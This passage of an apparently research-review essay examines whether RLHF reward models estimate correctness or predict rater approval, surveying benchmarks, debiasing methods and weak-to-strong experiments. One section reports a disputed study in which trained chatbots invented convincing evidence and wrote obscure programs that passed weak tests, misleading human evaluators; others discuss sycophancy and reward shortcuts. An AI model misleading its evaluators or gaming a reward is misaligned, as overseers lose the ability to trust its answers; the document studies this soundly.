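The 70% consists of examples that both got right and examples that both got wrong. The 66% consists of examples that both got right and examples that only the reward model got right. So the examples that both got wrong outnumber those that only the reward model got right, by 4% of the total. This means that when the more predictable response was wrong, the reward model chose it more than half the time.

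One explanation is that predictability was a shortcut that worked in training. The rule picked the right response on 78% of the training examples for the shifts to distant tasks, and on 67% for the shifts that tested for particular failures. But the rule's accuracy in training correlated only weakly (0.2) with how much its mistakes overlapped with the reward model's on the test. Clymer and colleagues suggest that training may instead pick up whatever features were common in the text the network was first trained on, such as the manner of an agreeable person, though they describe the evidence for this as weak.

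These human-like mistakes don't support the view that reward models predict rater approval, because the training labels mostly recorded which response had followed the instruction and so contained few human mistakes to copy. The preference for human-like errors more likely came from the original language model, as did some of the biases in the previous section.

Increasing the model's size from 3 to 30 billion parameters improved accuracy on the shifts to distant tasks but not, on average, on the shifts that tested for particular failures. The larger models' mistakes also overlapped more with those of the predictability rule.

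Clymer and colleagues then judged responses by the network's activations, using difference-of-means probes built from good and bad responses. They measured each method's gain in accuracy over the predictability rule as a share of the accuracy the network could reach. On the 15 shifts they chose for their benchmark, the probes gained 12% and ordinary training gained 4%, out of a possible 48%. The probes performed at about chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts.

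Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from one shift, in which the shorter answer always won in training and the longer one always won in the test. On that shift, the activation method gained 63% and ordinary training gained nothing. But a random direction in the activations gained 52%, because ordinary training had produced a model that was wrong almost every time and even guessing was much better.

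For most of the shifts tested, replacing only about six of the 650 training examples with examples from the test task was enough to change the results completely. But the model that had learned to prefer short answers still preferred them even when a tenth of its training examples contradicted that preference.

Even a perfect score on these tests would not have refuted the approval reading. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all of them by imitating human judgement. Such a model would be much like the simulator of a careful observer that Christiano and colleagues describe.

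### Scoring the same models on preference and correctness

Frick, Li and colleagues tested the same reward models on both approval and correctness in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, made by 6,120 people. A reward model's score is how often it picks the answer the voter chose, excluding ties.

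The second part uses questions whose answers a computer can check. Four chatbots each made 32 attempts at every question, drawn from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and following precise instructions. Frick and colleagues generally dropped questions that a chatbot got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, partly to exclude lucky guesses backed by nonsensical reasoning. They then paired each chatbot's right answers with its own naturally occurring mistakes.

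| Reward model | Agrees with voters | Picks the correct answer | Picks the correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 68% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 62% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 52% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 44% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 58% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 54% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 49% |
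| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 74% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 59% |
| Length-only baseline | 59.8% | 46% | 31% |

The last row is a baseline that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with voters more often than three of the reward models did, but it picked the correct answer less often than chance. On programming questions, the longer program was correct only 31% of the time. A reward model that relied heavily on length could therefore predict approval moderately well while being useless for judging correctness.

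OffsetBias, whose developers used data constructed to remove common biases, shows the opposite pattern. It ranked second of the nine reward models on correctness and first on programs, but it agreed with voters slightly less often than the length baseline did. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between agreement with voters and overall correctness is only about 0.4, so predicting approval and recognising correct answers are somewhat different abilities.

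The two scores within a row aren't directly comparable because they have different ceilings. Every question in the second part has a correct answer, so a perfect judge would score 100%. Individual votes are less predictable because voters disagree. If 70% of them preferred one answer in every pair, even a perfect predictor of approval would score only 70%. Athene-RM-70B's 66.6% on votes may therefore be closer to perfect than its 69% on correctness.

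The two parts also use different prompts and answers, so a gap between the scores doesn't show what a reward model does when truth and approval conflict. To find out, researchers could ask Chatbot Arena voters to compare the right and wrong answers from the second part. Truth and approval would conflict in the pairs where most voters chose the wrong answer, and researchers would have a reliable answer key for those pairs.

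A reward model with noisy but unbiased estimates of correctness should pick the correct program in a pair more than half the time. InternLM2-7B-Reward did so only 44% of the time, so it seems to have favoured something that was more common in the wrong programs. Those pairs alone don't show whether Chatbot Arena voters would have favoured the same thing.

Frick and colleagues also report results for pairs in which voters chose the shorter answer. Athene-RM-70B agreed with voters on only 56% of these pairs, and the length baseline on 6%. Even a perfect predictor of approval would probably do worse on these pairs than overall. If most voters usually prefer the longer answer, pairs in which the shorter one won will include a disproportionate number of unusual votes. The low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the model uses length as a shortcut.

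The researchers then used each of the nine reward models to train a copy of the same chatbot, and collected 12,190 votes on the results. A reward model's agreement with voters predicted its chatbot's popularity better than correctness did, unsurprisingly, because both measurements came from the same kind of voter. When they adjusted the popularity scores for style, agreement with voters became slightly less predictive, while correctness predicted the scores as well as before.

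### Stronger models trained by weaker ones

Researchers rarely know exactly where human raters are wrong, but they can replace the raters with a weak AI model and count its mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced this design and tested it on reward modelling, among other tasks. A weak model, the teacher, learns from correct labels and then labels new examples. A stronger model, the student, learns only from the teacher's labels. The researchers have the correct labels for the new examples too, so each of the teacher's mistakes serves as a small conflict case.

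A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be exactly as accurate as the teacher. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports that students have often been more accurate than their teachers in mathematics, preference learning and other tasks. This gives some support to the correctness reading, since it suggests that a capable network can sometimes avoid reproducing the mistakes in its labels.

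But a student can beat its teacher while still copying most of its mistakes. Suppose the teacher labels 70% of pairs correctly. The student agrees with it on 90% of those pairs, and on 60% of the pairs that the teacher got wrong. The student's accuracy is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

The student is 5 points more accurate than its teacher overall, but it is right on only 40% of the pairs that the teacher got wrong. Researchers should therefore report the student's accuracy on those pairs as well as its overall accuracy.

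Le and colleagues asked whether the student's advantage lasts when the data changes. They used models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with teachers of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. They trained each student on one collection of preference pairs and tested it on others of the same broad type. Three collections were about helpfulness and three about harmlessness.

A student's advantage over its teacher on the original collection often shrank or disappeared on another. With Qwen models trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new pairs from the same data but by only 0.52 points on a collection called RAIL. An alternative method, which encourages the student to make confident predictions, recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on the correct labels. The percentage is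 so large because the strong model was barely better than the teacher, so even a small gain was many times the gap. On another harmlessness collection, the same student did worse than its teacher.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on the teacher's labels pulls the student's internal representations towards features peculiar to one dataset, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the original network's activations. For students trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, this raised the advantage over the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But even with the penalty, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on the Anthropic data.

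These results seem to favour the shortcut reading, since a student that had learned something general should keep its advantage across collections. However, each collection has its own raters and instructions, so a student that correctly learned what one group approves of might do badly with another for that reason alone. The "correct" labels in this study are also recorded preferences, so a student that improves on its teacher has moved closer to what raters approve of, not necessarily closer to the truth. To test the correctness reading, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with answers a computer can check.

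*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the main limits come from the teacher and the training objective. It also recommends against training the student for too long, because the student may overfit the teacher's labels. That risk matches the earlier calculation, in which a model lowered its loss by learning where its raters go wrong.

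### A disputed experiment on misleading people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known experiment that seemed to show what happens when training rewards approval. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on two difficult tasks. In one, the chatbot chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then judged whether the answers were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

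The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming task had no reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had tended to write a few simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
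|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. With the first reward model, evaluators became less accurate than chance. The trained chatbots invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

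Wen and colleagues presented this as the unintended result of a standard training method. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and challenged that description in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They found that both reward models scored the chatbot's answers without the passage, using only the question, the two options and the chatbot's argument. The first reward model had also been trained without the passages.

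A table in an appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also leaves the passage out of the chatbot's inputs, although the chatbot received part of it, so readers could hardly have noticed the problem.

The chatbot also lacked information. The code cut each passage so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the shortened versions insufficient to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the chatbot gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the chatbot's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged denser code.

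They then reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. However, they had also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, changed the reward model's prompt, and asked the chatbot to reason before answering. When they kept those changes but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. The passages therefore made a large difference, but the original drop in accuracy had disappeared even without them.

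The rerun covered only one of the three versions. It included no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether people would still have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment reveals little about how often standard training has that effect.

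In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and that earlier research on supervising AI had used similar restrictions. They also said that training software commonly cuts off long text and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They still considered the result unintended because they had never instructed the chatbot to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception.

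The reply is reasonable about intention, since a developer could make the same choices without wanting a misleading chatbot, but it is less convincing about realism. Chandna and colleagues note that judges in the earlier research had other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. The evaluators in this experiment could also consult the passage, so unlike the reward model, they had a chance to catch an invented quotation.

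Some of the original findings hold despite the critique. After the chatbot was trained, evaluators accepted more wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only truly correct answers, correctness rose and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. The choice of reward therefore mattered, but these results don't show what the reward models had learned to track.

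### When the reward model cannot see the evidence

A reward model can respond only to its input, so if two passages support opposite answers and it is given neither, it must assign the same argument the same reward whichever passage applies. Even a perfect estimator of correctness would then have to judge the argument by how plausible it looked.

Suppose 70% of the training arguments that contain two fluent quotations support the right answer. An ideal estimator that can't see the passages would give every such argument a reward corresponding to a 70% chance of being right, even if all its training labels were accurate. That reward is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the reward for an argument with an even chance. A chatbot could then guess between the two options, invent two fluent quotations, and earn the higher reward every time while being right only half the time.

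When the evidence is missing, a persuasive argument is both the best sign of a correct answer and what raters would approve of. The correctness and approval readings therefore make much the same prediction, and the original experiment can't distinguish between them. The rerun is somewhat more informative, because a reward model trained on people's votes helped raise accuracy once the passage was available. But the rerun didn't isolate questions that voters would get wrong, so the reward model may still have been predicting the approval of people who could check the passage.

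Before running a conflict test, researchers should give a capable reader exactly the text that the reward model receives, and discard any question the reader can't answer from it. They can then use the reward model to score each remaining pair of answers with and without the evidence. If the evidence shows that the persuasive answer is false but its reward advantage stays the same, the evidence isn't affecting the model's comparison. Showing raters the same two versions would reveal whether they ignore the evidence too.

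## Retraining on better data

It is hard to test whether better data will remove a reward model's biases, because "better" can mean at least four things. Developers can collect more labels from the same raters, select more carefully among the labels they already have, give the raters more information, or check the labels against the truth. The three readings differ most on collecting more labels from the same raters, which has also produced the least improvement.

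### More labels from the same raters

Only the correctness reading predicts that extra labels of the same kind will reduce bias.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Working with an early version of the collection, they added 12 million uncurated pairs, and the resulting reward model was no better than the one they started with. The pairs came from many different raters, many of them AI models, so this isn't a pure test of adding labels from the same people. The result still counts against the expectation that errors average out as data is added.

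Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined what a reward model takes from individual labels. They trained the same small Llama model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, so that each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. For each pair they then computed

memorisation = average P(correct choice | pair in training) − average P(correct choice | pair left out).

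A high value means that the model predicts the rater's choice well only after seeing it.

In PRISM, a dataset in which users compared answers from 21 chatbots, one of the clearest predictors of whether reward models memorised a comparison was which chatbots had written the two answers. The reward models had learned to favour the style of the popular chatbots, and they memorised comparisons that a less popular one won. In a second dataset, where the same chatbot wrote all the answers to a prompt, the models memorised choices by users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. On unseen pairs from both datasets, the models relied heavily on length and on whether the answer complied with the request.

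Verhoeven and colleagues regard these patterns as shortcuts. Chatbot identity is a plausible one, since it can't make a particular answer better. But the favoured chatbots were mostly those that people preferred, so recognising their style is a reasonable way to predict approval. A pair in which the less popular chatbot won may also record an unusual vote, which any good predictor would get wrong until it was trained on that label. The results better support the claim that many of the extra labels teach the network individual exceptions.

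### Selecting among existing labels

Careful selection can remove random errors, which should help on any reading. It can also remove or reverse labels that favour a surface feature. The bias should then shrink on the approval reading too, simply because the remaining labels reflect different tastes. A more informative test is whether the reward model also gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the same style.

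RM-Bench allows this comparison. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), it tests whether reward models miss subtle differences in content and whether style sways them. Each right and wrong answer comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the Easy ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

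In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used these groups to debias a reward model without collecting new pairs. They estimated how giving each of about 74,500 Skywork training pairs slightly more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They used these estimates to calculate weights for the pairs that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, then retrained it with those weights. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the roughly 5% of pairs whose weights were negative.

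Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on Easy fell by almost the same amount, from 87.6% to 73.6%. On ordinary chat questions the style bias all but vanished, with 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard. Yet accuracy on the Normal chat questions was 74.3%, against 73.2% before. The model had stopped favouring elaborate answers without becoming noticeably better at telling right from wrong. (The gain on Hard is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights.)

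Retraining also lowered accuracy on Easy from 96.3% to 52.2% for harmless requests that a cautious chatbot might refuse. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which raters had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. Those labels looked like a preference for length, although the raters presumably wanted an answer.

### Planting a bias and training it out

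Researchers seldom know whether a feature influenced the raters or was merely correlated with their choices. They can rule out the first by adding the feature after the raters have finished. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, did this with the phrase "Yes, you are right." They inserted it into 20%, 40% or 80% of the training data from HelpSteer3, adding it to the chosen answer in 30%, 50% or 70% of those cases and to the rejected answer in the rest. To test the models, they added the phrase to rejected answers and measured how accuracy changed.

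| How often the phrase went to the chosen answer | Ordinary model, without and with the phrase | Debiased model, without and with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% → 90.7% | 88.0% → 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% → 85.3% | 86.2% → 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% → 79.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

These figures are for the heaviest contamination, 80%. The ordinary model followed the planted correlation in both directions. When the phrase had usually appeared in the winning answer, adding it to a bad answer made the model choose that answer more often, and when it had usually appeared in the losing answer, the model chose answers containing it less often.

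This is a shortcut by construction, since no rater saw the phrase. But an ideal predictor of the labels would also learn it, because the training data alone can't show whether a correlation was planted or reflects a real taste for flattery. If the phrase accompanies the winner 70% of the time whatever else the answers contain, it should add log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the reward. At 50% it should add nothing, and at 30% it should subtract 0.85.

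To remove the bias, Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the reward model's hidden states which of the two answers had the phrase. They trained the reward model to predict the labels while making the classifier's task as hard as possible. This worked well in the 70% condition, where it cut the loss of accuracy from 6.7 points to 1.0. The 50% result is less reassuring. A model that ignored the phrase should be equally accurate with and without it, but the debiased model was 4.1 points more accurate when the phrase marked the bad answer. It seems to have learned to penalize the phrase slightly, which counts as a success on the researchers' measure.

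They also planted a preference for formatting, using pairs in which the answers differed only in that the one labeled better had bold type or a list. These pairs made up only about 2% of the data, but the ordinary reward model preferred bold answers 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Dropping the planted pairs brought both figures close to 50%, but it also lowered the scores on all four parts of RewardBench by between 3.7 and 7.6 points, so deleting bad labels can do harm. The reason is unclear, since the model could learn nothing about content from the dropped pairs.

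### Better-informed raters

All three readings allow for improvement when raters learn more. The best evidence comes from the rest of the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, which trained its final reward models on 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

The selection had two stages. In the first, human annotators checked a small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code, but they remained responsible for the verdict. A group of AI models then labelled further pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers tested a reward model against the human labels and looked for new pairs resembling its mistakes. For each tested pair, they retrieved eight similar ones if the reward model gave the human's choice a probability p of at most 0.5, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p was higher. This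 stage produced about a million pairs.

The second stage involved no people. The researchers kept a pair without relabelling it if the label already matched their best reward model's prediction, and asked the AI models about the rest. They also filtered the pairs with another reward model, trained only on human-checked labels. This processes millions of pairs efficiently, but it could miss a bias that the old labels shared with both reward models.

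Liu and colleagues measured how much each component contributed to the average score on several benchmarks. Selection by AI models alone added 0.1 points, while human selection added 2.3. They then had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and started each time from a reward model that scored 71.0.

- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4.
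- With AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, they raised it to 72.1.
- With the notes, search engines and other tools, they raised it to 74.2.

The first gain may not be real, since the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points when the researchers compared them beforehand. The same people reviewed the pairs throughout, so what they could look up mattered far more than reviewing the pairs again.

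The researchers also reversed the labels on the pairs they had discarded and added the pairs back, which improved the reward model further. Reversing random labels would not have helped, so the discarded labels must have been wrong more often than right, at least by the annotators' standard.

### Scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, the successor to RewardBench, largely from new prompts written by people. They found that reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that it has 1,865 cases in six categories, and in most of them the reward model must pick the best of four answers. Guessing would therefore score about 25% on those, compared with 50% on RM-Bench.

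| Reward model | Year | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 2024 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 2024 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
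| The same, with reversed labels added | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | 2026 | – | – | – | 91.5 | 85.0 |

The last row comes from *Skill-RM* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge. Most of the progress happened between 2024 and the middle of 2025. A year later, Skill-RM performed about as well as the standard Skywork-V2 model and still worse than the version with reversed labels.

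The most important gain is in the Normal column, which rose from 74.2% to 95.0% between the two generations of Skywork's Llama model. A weaker preference for formatting can't explain this gain, because the responses being compared have the same style. Better data made the reward model much better at identifying the right answer, which reweighting the old labels had not done.

The remaining bias also depends on the network. All the standard V2 models trained on the same 26 million pairs, but the gap between Normal and Hard was 23 points for the smallest Qwen model, 16 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and under 9 for the Llama model of the same size. A network that can't find the mistake in an answer has little except style to judge by, so some of its apparent preference for style may be a way of guessing which answer is correct.

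The same standard Llama model did much worse in Fein and colleagues' tests of hedging and agreement with users who are wrong. Data that removes the biases in a popular benchmark doesn't necessarily remove others.

### Where the pressure goes

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In the length-penalty experiment from *Reward Bias Substitution*, answers became shorter but also more confident and less accurate on trivia. A developer could easily have missed this, because accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test stayed the same. Stated confidence also predicted correctness less well, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Sycophancy, however, did not change significantly.

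The paper explains the general mechanism. A typical correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on a feature φ across a set of benchmark answers, and then subtracts that contribution:

corrected reward = reward − g·φ,

where g is the feature's weight in the best linear approximation to the reward. On the benchmark, the linear dependence on φ falls to zero and the weights of the other measured features stay the same. But the chatbot that trains on the corrected reward writes different answers, in which the features may be related differently.

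Suppose a reward adds 1 point per unit of length and 1 per unit of confidence, and that both features are normally distributed with variance 1 in the chatbot's answers. In the idealised version of RLHF with β = 1, training shifts the average of each feature by its own weight plus the other feature's weight times their correlation. If confident answers tend to be short, with a correlation of −0.5, the original reward raises length and confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each. Without the reward for length, training lowers length by 0.5 and raises confidence by 1, twice as much as before. The reward for confidence is unchanged, but the reward for length no longer favours longer, less confident answers. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, confidence would rise by 1 with or without the reward for length.

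The benchmark results would be identical for both chatbots. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves the general point by constructing four starting chatbots for which the same correction has four different effects:

- quality improves and no other bias changes;
- quality improves but another bias shifts;
- another bias shifts and quality does not improve;
- quality falls without any other bias shifting.

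A developer cannot tell these four apart using a score that depends only on a fixed set of benchmark answers, such as accuracy on RM-Bench or RewardBench 2, even if the score includes the true quality of every answer. The developer can separate them by training chatbots on the original and corrected rewards, then measuring quality and the other biases in what the chatbots write. This guards only against the biases the developer thought to measure.

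The researchers surveyed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. Five showed a drop in quality in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better answers after training or selection but didn't adequately track the other biases, and the remaining 13 didn't measure quality at that stage.

They also retested a method that adjusts rewards for length after training. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The second measurement matters more for best-of-N, which also compares answers to the same prompt. For one reward model, the adjustment lowered best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics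 by 3.6 points.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that the most accurate judge didn't always produce the best chatbot, in tests of chatbots trained with different versions of a judge that reasons before scoring. A chatbot trained with an improved judge reached a higher peak than one trained with the unimproved judge, 803 on a chess-style rating scale, but later fell to 501. At the same point, the other chatbot was at 542.

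Reducing one bias is weak evidence that the reward has become a better estimate of correctness. The evidence is stronger if the answers selected using the reward also become more accurate.

### Labels checked against the truth

Training a reward model on verified labels should improve it on the kinds of question that were verified, whether it estimates correctness or predicts rater approval. If it estimates correctness, the improvement should also carry over to questions nobody checked. Clymer and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it will, because some of their models still favored tempting wrong answers on new tasks even though the training labels were mostly right.

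Instead of relying on that kind of generalisation, developers can check each answer as they score it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, kept ArmoRM's reward and added the results of separate checks:

total reward = λ·(preference reward) + Σᵢ wᵢ·(result of check i).

One check asks a language model to find factual claims on which two answers differ, gather evidence about them and score each answer. Another writes and runs a short program to test requirements such as a word limit. A separate component decides which checks a prompt needs. All the weights are set to 1.

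With GPT-4o mini doing the checking, accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions rose from ArmoRM's 34.6% to 60.2% on the Hard set and from 76.7% to 86.0% on the Normal set. Removing the factual check lowered the average of the two from 73.1% to 54.0%, slightly below ArmoRM alone. When asked to judge the answers directly, GPT-4o mini scored only 15.0% on the Hard questions, so the step-by-step procedure mattered a lot.

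ArmoRM was as biased as before, but the factual check could now outweigh its score. This remedy is practical whether reward models estimate correctness badly or predict rater approval. However, it relies on the checker, which by default used only what the language model had learned in training and so could repeat a popular misconception. Peng and colleagues tried giving the checker a search engine, but that slightly lowered the scores, possibly because the search results contained irrelevant material.

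### Written principles and described evaluators

Another approach is to tell the raters what to value. *From Constitutions to Control* describes an experiment based on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers turned it into 329 criteria and used 89. Three AI models each ranked answers under the constitution's guidance and scored the same answers on every criterion. The researchers then defined a reward as a weighted sum of the scores, choosing the weights that best predicted each model's rankings.

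Sycophancy had a positive weight in the reward fitted to Gemma 3's rankings, a weight close to zero for Qwen3, and a negative weight for GPT-OSS. The three raters had the same instructions, so the difference came from how they applied them. This fits the approval reading, since the reward reproduced what each rater chose, whatever the rules said. Some doubt remains, because sycophantic answers may also be warmer or more encouraging, and the weight on one of 89 overlapping criteria can reflect those qualities too.

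A weighted sum lets developers see the problem and change the weight. The researchers tested this by asking chatbots to rate a text after the user said they liked or disliked it. Training with a larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings, including for kinds of text that were not in the training data.

They also deliberately biased some labels towards gender stereotypes in job recommendations. Standard reward models passed most of the bias on to the chatbots they trained. The weighted sum passed on very little, even though the labels were still biased, because its criteria could detect unequal treatment but not which gender benefited.

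Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that the evaluator will make mistakes, so during training they state in each prompt how reliable or biased the evaluator is. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data, in the hope that the model will behave accordingly. The method is for training chatbots, but one could train a reward model in much the same way by describing the rater in its prompt.

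In one experiment, a chatbot had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned a reward of s, the evaluator's level of suggestibility, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The prompt stated this level. When the researchers then described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, the chatbot accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. Training with mismatched descriptions didn't help (47.6%), so the chatbot must have used what the descriptions meant. The method worked in only six of nine runs.

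The experiment was also easier for the chatbot than it sounds. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, so agreeing with it earned more only when s was above 1. At the lower levels of s in training, rejecting the wrong answer already earned more, so the chatbot only had to continue a pattern it had seen.

Harris and colleagues' other experiment is closer to the case where no good evaluator is available. They trained a chatbot on political articles written from four partisan viewpoints, labelled each article with its viewpoint, and then asked the chatbot for unbiased writing. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. But the chatbot had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method recovered only part of the loss.

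### Holding the raters fixed

A serious objection to treating any of this as support for the correctness reading is that a model of approval also improves when its raters do. Suppose 40% of annotators choose the right answer to some question unaided, and 80% do so with a search engine. A perfect predictor of their choices would raise its log-odds for the right answer from log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41, which favours the wrong answer, to log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which favours the right one. Its accuracy would rise and its biases would shrink, even though it would still be predicting approval.

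On Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Skywork-Reward-V2's Llama model agreed with human voters 77.3% of the time, up from 62.2% for its predecessor, and picked correct answers 83.4% of the time, up from 62.5%. Both rates rose, so these figures don't show whether the model would score the correct answer or the one voters prefer higher when the two differ.

A better experiment would keep the raters the same, with the same time and tools, and change only which questions they label. The researchers would need an answer key and enough votes per pair to identify the conflict cases. They could then train copies of one network on three sets of equal size:

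- ordinary questions from a few subjects, where the raters are usually right;
- ordinary questions from many subjects;
- questions from many subjects, including a good number of conflict cases with the raters' own labels.

The test would use new conflict cases in which the right and wrong answers are balanced for length, formatting and confidence. It should include only questions that the network can answer after training on correct labels, so that ignorance isn't mistaken for deference to the raters.

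If the reward model estimates correctness, wider coverage should increase the right answer's advantage in reward, and most of that advantage should remain despite the mislabelled conflict cases in the third set. If it predicts rater approval, the third set should move the reward towards the raters' own log-odds. If it relies on a shortcut, it should give more reward to whichever answer has the favoured feature, and this effect should weaken only if the wider range of questions breaks the link between that feature and winning.

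A good result on the third set could still be misleading. As the earlier calculation showed, a network that can't predict its raters' mistakes will favour the right answer everywhere, even if its training target is approval. The researchers should therefore train another copy of the network to predict, from the question and answers, whether the raters will get a pair wrong. If it can't, they should add more conflict cases to the third set and repeat the experiment. If it can, and the reward still favours the right answer on those pairs, the approval reading would be hard to defend.

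## Probing the reward model for truth

The tests so far judge a reward model by its scores. If it scores the polished Sydney answer above the hesitant Canberra one, we can't tell from the scores whether the network failed to represent that Canberra was right, or represented it and scored Sydney higher anyway. Linear probes might distinguish these cases, because they read properties from the network's activations. But a direction that separates true answers from false ones is fairly easy to find, and finding one is less conclusive than it seems.

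### Why a truth direction decides little

The language model probably had such a direction before anyone turned it into a reward model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, worked with Gemma-2-9B-it, an ordinary chatbot whose weights they left unchanged. They gave it pairs of correct and incorrect answers based on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. For each feature they computed

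separation = share of correct answers that activate it − share of incorrect answers that activate it,

and they kept the 128 features with the highest values and the 128 with the lowest. A small network that saw only the hidden state's position along these 256 directions picked the correct answer in 93.6% of test pairs.

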